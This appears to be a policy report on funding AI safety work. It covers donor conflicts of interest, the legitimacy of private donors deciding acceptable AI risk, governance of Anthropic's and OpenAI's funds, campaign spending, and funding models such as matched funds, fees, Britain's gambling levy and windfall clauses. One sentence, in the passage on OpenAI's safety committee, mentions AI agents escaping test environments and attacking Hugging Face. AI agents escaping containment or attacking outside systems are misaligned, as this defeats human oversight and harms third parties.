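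Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to update a list of their relationships and financial interests at least once a year. The organization's lawyers can then bring in an independent reviewer or tell the person to withdraw. Staff also can't trade shares in companies on a restricted list. These rules are sensible for staff conflicts, but they don't address the main donors' stake in Anthropic, since donors, unlike staff, can't withdraw from a grant made with their own money. The donors could sell the stake, or let people with no AI shares decide on grants to evaluators.

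Standards elsewhere vary widely. The evaluator Apollo Research published its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. In March, Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on donations from developers' employees.

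Most Anthropic employees can't pass the test on share sales until the lock-up ends next spring. They could still fund much work where the conflict matters less, such as training newcomers or studying open-weight models from other companies. Evaluators need the strictest rules, but they are a small part of the field. METR raised its $71 million in commitments while turning down money from people it works with at AI companies, which suggests that a good evaluator can be selective about its funders.

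## Testing legitimacy: who may decide how AI risk is handled

A donor could be fully independent and still face an objection about legitimacy. Suppose a retired judge who has never owned a share in an AI company inherits $10 billion and spends it on AI safety with excellent judgement. She decides that a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe is acceptable for a very useful model, and the evaluators she funds build their tests around that figure. She may be right, but the people who would die in the catastrophe didn't choose her to make that decision and can't take that power from her.

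She lacks legitimacy, a rightful claim to make decisions that bind or affect the public. In a democracy, legitimacy usually comes from authorisation (people chose the decision-maker or the procedure) and accountability (they can demand reasons and remove someone who decides badly). Good motives and expertise don't provide authorisation or accountability.

### The case against leaving it to donors

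Rob Reich's book *Just Giving* (2018) disputes the idea that philanthropists are spending only their own money. Many American donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income, so the Treasury pays for part of each gift. In a Stanford Social Innovation Review article based on the book, Reich puts the cost to the Treasury at more than $50 billion in 2016. The rich get more back per dollar given because they pay higher tax rates.

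The subsidy can be large for gifts of shares. Suppose an Anthropic employee in the top tax bracket has long held $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing. Selling them would leave about $762,000 after federal capital gains tax. Giving them to a donor-advised fund avoids that tax and can save about $350,000 in income tax. The gift therefore costs the employee about $412,000 and the Treasury about $588,000. The Treasury's cost is lower if the employee would never have sold the shares. A co-founder who gave billions at once would get a smaller subsidy per dollar, because the law limits each year's deduction to a fraction of income.

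Reich would object to very large philanthropy even without the tax break. Democracies promise citizens an equal chance to influence public life, and a billionaire's foundation has far more influence than an ordinary voter. Voters cannot remove a donor like Bill Gates, and grantees seldom complain because they hope for another grant.

John D. Rockefeller sought public approval for his foundation by asking Congress for a charter. His advisers offered to cap its assets at $100 million and to let a group that included the president and the chief justice veto its trustees. Congress never passed the bill, and New York chartered the foundation in 1913 without those conditions.

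Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich, calls his idea of accountability too formal, because informal pressures restrain even federal judges, who don't face elections. But the comparison helps Reich on authorisation, because an elected president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) makes fun of the argument by applying it to authors, who also exercise unaccountable power through their books, potentially forever. The joke shows that power isn't objectionable just because it is unaccountable. But a small AI safety group can't ignore the funder that supplies most of its field's grants as easily as readers can ignore a book.

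The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that philanthropy can be wrong even when it does good, because it gives the rich outsize influence and because it can be paternalistic. A donor can be paternalistic without forcing anyone, if it uses a stronger bargaining position to steer people's choices because it trusts its own judgement more than theirs. If Anthropic's fund gave displaced workers vouchers for courses it had chosen, the workers might well benefit, but the company would be deciding how they should rebuild their lives. A donor can't answer these complaints about power and unequal relationships by pointing to good results, and Harding (2023) similarly separates them from complaints about where the money goes.

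Chiara Cordelli's *The Privatized State* (2020) is mainly about governments that outsource public work, such as running prisons or welfare programmes. Its argument draws on Immanuel Kant and runs roughly as follows:

1. People who live together need binding answers about what each may do to the others, such as how much danger a factory may impose on its neighbours.
2. If a private person supplies the answer, everyone else has to live under that person's will, even if the answer is fair.
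3. Public institutions avoid this problem only if they act in everyone's name, within a mandate from citizens and for reasons that citizens can share.
4. A government that hands such decisions to private bodies brings back the problem it exists to solve. A contract can't cure this, because no contract covers every choice the contractor will have to make.

On this view, the private testers in Dario Amodei's proposal could measure how much a model helps people make a weapon, but a public body would have to decide how much help is too much. The argument also applies to frontier developers, which now make many of these choices without a public mandate.

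### The case for private initiative

Reich's own defence of foundations fits AI safety well. He argues that they can test ideas that governments later adopt, a role he calls "discovery", according to Stanford PACS, Stanford University's philanthropy centre. Donors were paying for AI safety research by 2015, eight years before Britain opened the first government AI safety institute. A government agency asking for the same money in 2015 would have had to justify to voters spending it on the risks of machines that didn't exist.

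This defence justifies donors in starting a field, and perhaps in keeping it going until governments notice. It is a much weaker reason to let donors make the final decisions, because discovery is valuable to a democracy only if the public gets to judge the results.

Having many donors also helps, because someone with a good idea that one grant committee rejects can apply to another. Thousands of Anthropic employees giving from their own accounts could make AI safety funding much more varied than it has been under one dominant funder. They will add less variety if they all follow the same few advisers.

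Having a variety of donors also can't settle questions that need one answer for everyone. Ten donors can fund ten theories of alignment, but a model is either on the market or not, and everyone faces the consequences.

Elected governments also neglect people who can't vote, including everyone not yet born. A catastrophe that killed billions would harm far more people than the current electorate, and a donor who cares about the next thousand years may represent their interests better than a legislator facing an election in two years. This is a serious criticism of democratic authority, but future people haven't authorised the donor any more than the legislator. A state can also give them a representative, as Wales did when a 2015 law created its Future Generations Commissioner.

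The limits of national authority raise a similar problem. Congress can authorise an agency to regulate American companies, but Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and Congress can't consent on Nigeria's behalf to a risk that might kill Nigerians. Donors have supported work in many countries, and no election forces them to put one country's citizens first.

The last two arguments show that a national government has an incomplete claim to decide, but they don't show that a few hundred shareholders should decide instead. They do give donors a good reason to fund people whom governments leave out, such as researchers in countries with no AI safety institute.

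### The Gates Foundation at the WHO

The WHO is an example of a public institution with a large private donor. The Gates Foundation gave it about $830 million in 2022 and 2023 combined, a little over a tenth of the WHO's income, and only the United States and Germany gave more. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so the foundation may now be its largest funder.

Governments' compulsory dues had fallen to less than a fifth of the WHO's budget, and donors specify how most of the rest is used. Margaret Chan, who then led the organisation, told the New York Times in 2014 that donors' interests drove her budget. Much of the Gates money has gone to eradicating polio, and much less to work on heart disease or basic health systems.

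The clearest complaint came from Arata Kochi, the head of the WHO's malaria programme. In a 2007 memo that the New York Times later obtained, he warned that the foundation was funding so many leading malaria scientists that independent reviewers were becoming hard to find. He also objected to pressure to recommend a preventive drug for infants before he thought the evidence was good enough. The WHO recommended it in 2010, after more research. Kochi may therefore have been wrong about the drug, but his worry about reviewers would still matter, and a field as small as AI safety could easily have the same problem.

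Defenders of the foundation can point out that member states launched the polio campaign in 1988, twelve years before the foundation took its present form. Cases of wild polio have since fallen by more than 99%. On this view, the foundation mostly helps governments do what they have already agreed to do. That is true of polio, but it doesn't explain why polio gets so much more money than other goals the same governments agreed on.

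The foundation can speak at the World Health Assembly as an organisation in "official relations" with the WHO, but it has never had a vote there. Member states choose the director-general and adopt rules, and in May 2025 they adopted a pandemic agreement by 124 votes to none. The foundation also can't declare an international health emergency or order a country to report an outbreak.

Governments can also reduce the foundation's influence over the WHO by paying more themselves. In 2022 they agreed to raise their dues gradually to half of the WHO's core budget. AI safety has no body like the World Health Assembly, so governments can't outvote the biggest donors, who shape its agenda.

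### Who controls the new AI funds

The public has little say over Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told AFP (carried by eNCA) that "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities. Reich's objection to unaccountable power applies in full, but his objection to tax subsidies hardly applies, because a company gets no charitable deduction for moving shares into an LLC it wholly owns.

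The fund answers to Anthropic's seven-seat board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose three directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove the other four. The trust could therefore appoint a majority that would change how the fund spends its money.

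That is a real check on the founders, but the public has no part in it. The founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. The trust agreement isn't public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people. TIME found no obvious way for the public to sue the board for neglecting its mission.

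The fund's idea of paying people affected by AI would require identifying them, which Wolfolds says may be the hardest part. Someone refused unemployment benefit can appeal, but a worker the fund overlooked would have no right of appeal unless Anthropic created one.

Politicians have already attacked the donors' values. Olson reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, publicised a 2010 blog post in which Amodei called an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse" than an infant's. Amodei was explaining his own donations, and health economists often make similar comparisons. Britain's health service relies on a public body that weighs years of life against the cost of treatment. That body publishes its methods and hears appeals, which a private donor with the same view need not do.

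The OpenAI Foundation is subject to more public oversight. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review such changes, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. Voters elect the attorney general, so they have at least indirect influence over how the foundation uses its power, but they can't choose which diseases or AI risks it funds.

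The weak point in the foundation's supervision of the company is that the two boards share members. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, only two of the foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who was appointed about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second such director. The other nine are supposed to supervise a company they also help run. They must take yearly training on their separate duties, but Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

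Kolter testified in court that the committee had on two occasions formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. But the coalition found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. Outsiders also don't know whether the committee had heard about earlier escapes from test environments before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

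Formal power may also fail in a crisis. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who removed him then left. In Fortune (2026), the law professor Jesse Fried argues that such arrangements should be designed for future directors, who may behave very differently from the present ones.

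### Campaign money and a draft law

Political spending raises a different question because the donors are trying to influence the people who hold public authority. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). The terms bar the group from using either gift to influence a candidate's election. Anthropic said the money would support public education and policy work.

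That restriction is weaker than it sounds, because if Anthropic pays for a group's policy work, the group can spend more of its other income on elections. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic had therefore supplied at most a quarter of the total by then. The group has ties to three super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to one of them in May.

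The main opposing group, Leading the Future, wants lighter regulation. It planned to spend $125 million this year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). That is about twelve times what Congress gave CAISI for the 2026 fiscal year. CIO Insider's *Anthropic puts $20 million into a super PAC operation* (2026) names OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm invested in OpenAI, among the group's funders. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending $10 million to each of two affiliated groups, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

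Both sides spent money on the Manhattan congressional race of Alex Bores, who favours AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that by February a super PAC backed by AI billionaires had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and that Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to help him. Although voters still made the choice, people with money in AI paid for much of what voters heard about the race.

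Anthropic has also drafted a confidential AI bill, which it had been circulating in Congress when Politico published it on October 16. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), evaluators would need no licence under the bill, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Amodei's published proposal, by contrast, had the government license private testers.

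Companies often draft bills for legislators, and a law gets its authority from the legislature's vote, whoever drafted it. But busy legislators may not notice what a company has left out. The leak helped in this case, because critics might otherwise have seen the bill only after a member of Congress had introduced it. Safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

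### Which decisions need public authorisation

Most AI safety work doesn't impose rules on anyone, so it needs no public mandate. A useful test for when a mandate is needed is whether a decision exposes people to danger, or overrides their rights, without letting them refuse.

| Decision | Is public authorisation needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for ordinary research or training | No | Nobody has to take part, and other donors can back other ideas |
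| Paying for an experiment that could cause a disaster | Yes | It endangers people who never agreed to it |
| Designing a test or proposing a standard | No | Companies and officials remain free to reject it |
| Deciding how much risk to the public is acceptable | Yes | Everyone has to live with the answer |
| Setting the pass mark for a compulsory test | Yes | It determines who may release a model |
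| Holding back one's own model | No | A company has no general duty to sell a product |
| Stopping another company's model | Yes | It overrides that company's rights |

From 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make dangerous viruses spread more easily, but the pause didn't cover privately funded work. Limits on government funding also wouldn't cover a private grant to train an AI model to attack computer networks so that researchers could study it, which is why such a grant might need outside approval.

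Nuclear regulation shows how a public body can set an acceptable level of risk. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident. Engineers can estimate whether a plant meets that goal, but the commission could not have calculated whether to choose 0.1% or 1%. The commission asked for public comments before choosing, and Congress could have overruled it.

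An AI regulator could do the same. Donors could pay for the risk estimates and for several competing proposals, as long as officials chose the limit and had to defend it in public. Holding public office wouldn't by itself make their decision legitimate. The export controls that took two Anthropic models offline in June came from an elected administration, but the public had no chance to comment on any standard of evidence for them.

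For now, developers decide how much risk to accept. Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI, Altman or a designated substitute makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, though the foundation's safety committee can intervene. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who makes the final decision there. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists as one of the company's goals that AI safety should be "a universal practice backstopped by law", which would put at least part of that decision in public hands.

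## Choosing an arrangement: matched funds, fees, levies and taxes

A company can pay for safety work without controlling it. Governments have arranged this in several ways, from accepting a company's gifts to taxing its sales. As a government takes more control of the arrangement, it relies less on the company's goodwill but needs more legislation.

### A government programme that accepts company money

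The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research with public, charitable and company money. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million from backers that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Canada's AI safety institute. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government and others later brought the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that Amazon's contribution includes £5 million in cloud computing credits.

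More than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required a project to be relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and its team to look capable of finishing it. Each shortlisted applicant spent several weeks improving the proposal with one of the institute's researchers. A separate panel then assessed the applications, and a selection board made the decisions. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the researchers took no part in judging the proposals they had helped improve, to avoid "advocacy bias".

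The rules do less to limit company influence, since they also let each funder score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence the selection process. That is believable for the first round, because OpenAI joined months after applications closed and paid for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. But Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the start, and the rules would have let them do their own scoring. Companies could also influence the choice of topics through the expert advisers who, according to UK AISI, guide the programme's research focus. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* named Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, as one of them. The institute could fix most of these problems by ending the separate scoring and keeping developers' directors off the advisory board.

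Nobody can make the contributors pay again. The institute has power over its grantees because it normally pays them monthly, after they report progress, but it has no power over its contributors. In February 2026 the UK government said a second round would open that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. This change would have badly let down a researcher who had turned down a job to wait for the second round.

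Even so, the Alignment Project compares well with what developers have set up themselves. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists started in late 2023, has a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Alignment Project has more than three times as much, and a public body runs its competition.

Donors can also support public bodies indirectly by paying for outside experts those bodies need. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, made five grants in the first half of 2026 to strengthen AI regulators and the institutions around them. It argues that regulators have the authority to test frontier models but lack the means. This fairly describes the EU AI Office, but the British and American institutes still need developers' consent, and grants cannot remove that requirement.

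### A research institute that both sides pay for

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) studies how air pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle makers it regulates have funded it jointly since 1980, according to the EPA. Each side typically provides half of the core budget, according to Wikipedia's *Health Effects Institute*. The EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2015-2020)* records a grant of $25 million over five years, which implies a core budget of about $10 million a year, the same as CAISI's appropriation.

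One committee of scientists, rather than either sponsor, chooses the studies, and a second committee reviews the results before HEI publishes them. HEI's first chair was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had fired, so few people could accuse him of giving in to pressure. Congress still wanted to check, so its auditors at GAO reviewed the quality and credibility of HEI's research in *Air Quality Standards* (1986). At the time, 24 car and engine makers were helping to pay for that research.

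HEI's best-known test came after the EPA tightened its limits on fine particles in 1997. Down To Earth's *Drive against diesel* describes the two studies that the new limits relied on. Harvard researchers followed more than 8,000 people in six cities for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study by the American Cancer Society covered 552,138 people. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality.

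Harvard and the cancer society instead agreed to let HEI organise a re-analysis. HEI chose a team under Daniel Krewski, a Canadian statistician, and gave it the confidential records. The team first compared a sample of the original records with the data the researchers had used, then repeated the published calculations. For the six cities it got 28%, compared with the published 26%. It then tried other statistical models and added other pollutants. The link between particles and deaths mostly held, although it was stronger among people with less education, and sulphur dioxide seemed to matter too.

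HEI published the re-analysis in 2000. Vehicle makers could hardly call it biased against them when they had paid for half of HEI's work, and environmental groups could see that it broadly confirmed the original findings. Industry groups kept fighting the new limits in court, but mainly over what the law allowed the EPA to consider. The agreement about the data eventually ended. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* reports that Scott Pruitt, who ran the EPA under President Trump, revived the charge of "secret science", even though a 2017 study of Medicare records had again supported the main conclusion.

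AI safety has a very similar problem with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. An institute funded equally by government and developers could examine that evidence and report whether it supports METR's estimate, without publishing anything useful to a competitor.

But HEI needed Harvard's permission, and an AI equivalent would need Anthropic's unless a law required access. HEI also leaves enforcement entirely to the EPA, which can act on a finding even if vehicle makers dislike it. Without a regulator to act on its findings, an AI institute would produce trustworthy reports that a developer could ignore.

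### Fees for reviewing drugs

Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. The fee for a full application rose from $100,000 at the start to about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. The company pays whether or not the FDA approves the drug. In return, the FDA promises to finish most reviews by a deadline, but it still decides whether the drug can be sold.

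The fees paid for many more reviewers and made the process much faster. Congress's auditors found that the median approval time for a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. They also found that companies later withdrew about 3.1% of new drugs for safety reasons in the eight years before the fees and about 3.5% in the eight years after, a difference too small to blame on the fees.

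In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. If they were right, the harm came from the deadlines that companies got in return for their fees, and a fee without a deadline would avoid it.

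The arrangement has also given the industry some influence over the agency's priorities. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal FDA officials negotiate the review targets with drug companies. For the first decade, the law let the FDA spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring their side effects after they went on sale. Patients needed both, but companies had more reason to pay for the reviews. Congress relaxed the restriction in 2002.

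The law contains a useful protection against crowding out. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress also keeps spending a minimum amount of tax money on drug reviews, so legislators can't simply replace taxes with fees.

An AI regulator could charge for each model it reviews, but only after a law gives it the power to refuse approval. Drug companies pay millions of dollars for a review because they can't sell a new drug otherwise. If CAISI charged for a voluntary test, a developer could decline it. Fees would therefore work much better under the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, than under the present system.

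Review deadlines would be riskier for AI than for drugs. Developers release new models every few months and would press for reviews that took days. Perhaps only ten companies would pay the fees, so losing the goodwill of one or two would also make the negotiations every five years very uncomfortable. Congress could reduce both problems by setting the fees itself and promising companies competent staff instead of a deadline.

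### How Britain replaced gambling donations with a levy

A statutory levy is a compulsory charge on an industry, and the law reserves the money for a stated purpose. Britain imposed one on gambling companies in April 2025. It is the closest precedent for AI because the industry's voluntary donations had long paid for research into gambling harm and treatment for people who suffered from it.

Under the old system, the Gambling Commission, which licenses operators, told them to contribute each year but didn't say how much. Some paid "as little as £1 a year", according to Drink and Drugs News' *Government confirms compulsory levy for gambling operators*. Much of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that funded treatment services, researchers and public campaigns. The companies could therefore influence how much of this work took place, even without contacting researchers.

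Critics argued that GambleAware couldn't be independent of the gambling industry because the industry funded it. In 2022, NHS England stopped taking the charity's money for its gambling clinics, partly because some patients were uncomfortable with the source. A clinic may lose patients who distrust its funder, even if its care is excellent.

There is little evidence that the money distorted treatment itself. SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026) reported that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, found no sign that the industry had influenced services at GamCare, one of the main charities. Research is more vulnerable, because sponsors in other industries have often affected results or the choice of topics.

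GambleAware itself campaigned for a levy but hoped to keep the job of distributing the money, according to SBC News (2026). Ministers gave that job to public bodies instead. In the Big Issue, the charity accepted that "no charity, however effective, can replace a statutory system". GambleAware announced that its trustees had decided to close it by the end of March 2026.

The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* lists rates that depend on the type of gambling. Online operators pay 1.1% of the previous year's gross gambling yield, which is roughly what customers stake minus what they win. Casinos and betting shops pay 0.5%, bingo halls and adult arcades 0.2%, and family arcades 0.1%. The rates reflect differences in operating costs and in how harmful each kind of gambling is.

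The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. Focus Gaming News' *Concerns raised over UK gambling levy rollout* had reported that it was expected to raise about £100 million. The table shows how the government divides the money.

| Purpose | Share | Approximate yearly sum | Who allocates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 20% | £24m | UK Research and Innovation, with a small part for the Gambling Commission |
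| Prevention | 30% | £36m | The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID) in England, and the Scottish and Welsh governments |
| Treatment | 50% | £60m | NHS England, and the Scottish and Welsh governments |

The Gambling Commission collects the levy under ministers' direction and can take away the licence of an operator that doesn't pay. The Commission says it receives £2.8 million of the money for its own research in 2026/27. The UK government promised when it announced the levy that the industry would have no say over the spending.

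Ministers explained that a programme board supervises the bodies that allocate the money (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 2nd December 2025*, 2025). The government has also promised a formal review within five years and a yearly report on spending, and a minister expected the first report in summer 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Gambling*, 2026).

It is too early to know whether the levy has reduced gambling harm, but the money is reaching charities. *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations* (Evans, 2026) reports that OHID made the provisional awards in November, to organisations in England for 2026 to 2028. They range from £25,900 for a local brain injury charity to just over £4 million for GamCare. If the levy's yield stays the same, the awards will use a little over half of the prevention money for those two years. Several of the largest go to established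 charities, so the levy has changed who allocates the money more than which organisations do the work.

The changeover was much less orderly than the plan. OHID told charities the results of the first funding round 13 days before the new funding period, according to SBC News' *UK charity GLEN raises concerns over switch to government-backed bodies* (2026). That left charities that had lost their grants little time to warn staff and find other services for their clients. The government created a rescue fund for organisations that had relied on the voluntary system and failed to win levy money, but the fund offered only three months of support from April, according to DCMS's *Gambling Levy Transition Fund*.

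In March, SBC News reported that OHID wouldn't fund Gamban, which makes software that blocks gambling sites, because it was a limited company. A free service that included the software closed, and Gamban moved to paid subscriptions in England and Scotland. That November, OHID provisionally awarded it £2.71 million. AI safety groups could easily face the same problem, since some evaluators are companies and many are based abroad.

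Some people in the field also fear that ministers will politicise the research, according to Vixio's *GambleAware’s Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment*. The government isn't neutral, because it earns large sums from gambling taxes. Giving the research money to UK Research and Innovation provides some protection, because that body makes its own decisions about individual grants.

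The levy also took a long time to arrive. Ministers had the power to create it under the Gambling Act 2005 (UK government, *The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025*, 2025), but no government used that power for nearly 20 years. Even after the consultation opened in October 2023, the levy took 18 months to start, and most of the new grants took another year to begin. An AI levy would first need a new law.

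### What the same rates would raise from AI developers

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. That is $68 billion a year at the same pace, compared with about $50 billion for OpenAI. Gross gambling yield is close to what other businesses call revenue, so the rates can be applied directly:

levy yield = yearly revenue × levy rate

| Gambling levy rate | Anthropic alone ($68bn) | Anthropic and OpenAI ($118bn) |
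|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, the lowest | $68m | $118m |
| 0.5%, for casinos and betting shops | $340m | $590m |
| 1.1%, the highest | $748m | $1,298m |

At the lowest rate, Anthropic would pay nearly seven times CAISI's $10 million budget but less than half of the $155 million that governments now spend on AI safety. At the highest rate, it would pay almost five times current government spending and more than twice the $317 million in planned and proposed budgets. That is still less than the $1 billion that a regulator the size of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission might cost. At that rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together would pay about $300 million more than the regulator's cost.

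A legislator can also start from the budget and work back to the rate:

| Public budget to cover | Rate on Anthropic alone | Rate on Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Today's public spending, $155m | 0.23% | 0.13% |
| Planned and proposed budgets, $317m | 0.47% | 0.27% |
| Regulator the size of the NRC, $1bn | 1.5% | 0.85% |

These are low rates. If Anthropic passed the whole of a 1.1% levy on to customers, a $20 subscription would cost 22 cents more. If it had absorbed the levy in the third quarter, the $187 million charge would have raised its operating loss from $567 million to $754 million. Companies owe a levy on revenue even when they make no profit, which is good for the regulator's budget but hard on small developers. Britain doesn't collect its gambling levy from operators that owe less than £10. An AI levy would need a far higher threshold, so that it applied to frontier developers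 and not to every startup that uses their models.

Timing would matter more than it does for gambling. Britain charges its gambling levy on the previous year's yield. Anthropic's quarterly revenue a year ago was only $1.4 billion, and at that pace even the highest rate would have raised $62 million a year. A levy with the British time lag would therefore initially raise much less than the table suggests, and the regulator's budget would always be based on a smaller industry than the one it oversees. Charging the levy each quarter would fix that.

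The calculation also uses worldwide revenue. The United States might be able to charge American companies on all their sales, but other countries would probably have to follow the British gambling model and charge only for business done within their borders. If a twentieth of Anthropic's revenue came from Britain, the highest rate would raise about $37 million a year for the Treasury, less than half of what UK AISI spends now.

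A levy still ties safety funding to the fortunes of AI companies. In the two-company calculation, Anthropic supplies 58% of the money. But revenue is usually steadier than a share price, and a company can't withhold its payment because it dislikes a regulator's report. A regulator could also save part of the money raised in good years. Saving a fifth of $748 million each year for five years would build a reserve equal to a full year's income.

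### Windfall clauses and taxes

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a contract instead of a law, in which an AI company would promise now to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. Their illustrative schedule uses bands, like an income tax, set as shares of world economic output. The company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

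World output is about $120 trillion a year, so a company would start paying once its yearly profit passed about $120 billion. A company with a $1.2 trillion profit would pay 1% of the $1.08 trillion above the threshold, or $10.8 billion. Anthropic, which made an operating loss last quarter, would pay nothing.

A company that signs early, when such profits look remote, gives up very little and gains some public goodwill. Unlike the Anthropic co-founders' pledges, the promise would be a contract that a court could enforce. The company would pay, and an independent trust or another party named in the contract would decide how to spend the money.

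But the clause would pay out only after AI had transformed the economy, when much of the safety work should already have been done. O'Keefe and colleagues designed it mainly to share the benefits of AI, so its timing is more a mismatch with safety funding than a flaw in their proposal. A company might also move its profits to an affiliate that hadn't signed, or keep reinvesting so that it never reported a large profit. And any trust would find it hard to win a lawsuit against a company whose profits equalled 1% of the world's output.

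Taxes don't require consent, but the money usually goes into the general budget. Since April 2026, for example, British online casinos have paid a 40% duty on what they win from customers, in addition to the 1.1% levy for gambling harm. The Treasury can spend the duty on anything, but the law reserves the levy for gambling harm, so the levy does more for treatment despite being much smaller.

In 2025, Dario Amodei suggested a tax on AI revenue, with 3% as an example. A 3% tax would raise about $2 billion a year from Anthropic alone and $3.5 billion from Anthropic and OpenAI together, slightly more than all the new safety money that donors would provide in the middle case. But Amodei meant the tax for redistribution, because he expects AI to take many people's jobs. If a legislature passed such a tax, displaced workers would seek the revenue long before alignment researchers did.

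Taxing the owners instead could reduce safety funding. A Californian health workers' union wrote the 2026 Billionaire Tax Act, an initiative that set a one-time tax of 5% on residents worth more than $1 billion and reserved 90% of the proceeds for health care. Anthropic's co-founders own shares worth about $202 billion, including the 80% they have pledged. A 5% tax on all of these shares would take about $10 billion. If the founders sold shares to pay it and then gave away 80% of the rest, charities would receive about $8 billion less. Under the middle case's assumptions about the founders' giving, roughly $850 million of that would eventually have gone to outside AI safety work.

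Such a tax may still be fair, and many Californians would rather spend the money on hospitals. But a legislator who wants to fund AI safety needs to write that purpose into the law.

### Which arrangement suits which problem

| What is wrong | Arrangement that fits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Too little money this year | A public programme that accepts donations, like the Alignment Project | Contributors leave, or the programme doesn't run again |
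| Too little money for a permanent regulator | Licence fees or a levy | The agency promises companies speed in return |
| Researchers depend on developers | A levy that public bodies allocate | Ministers favour research that suits them |
| Each side distrusts the other's evidence | A jointly funded institute like HEI | Someone refuses to hand over the data |
| Nobody can compel a developer | A new law, with ordinary taxes or fees to pay for enforcement | The agency can't hire enough skilled staff |
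| Income rises and falls with share prices | A levy with a reserve, alongside donors who hold other assets | A later legislature repeals the levy |

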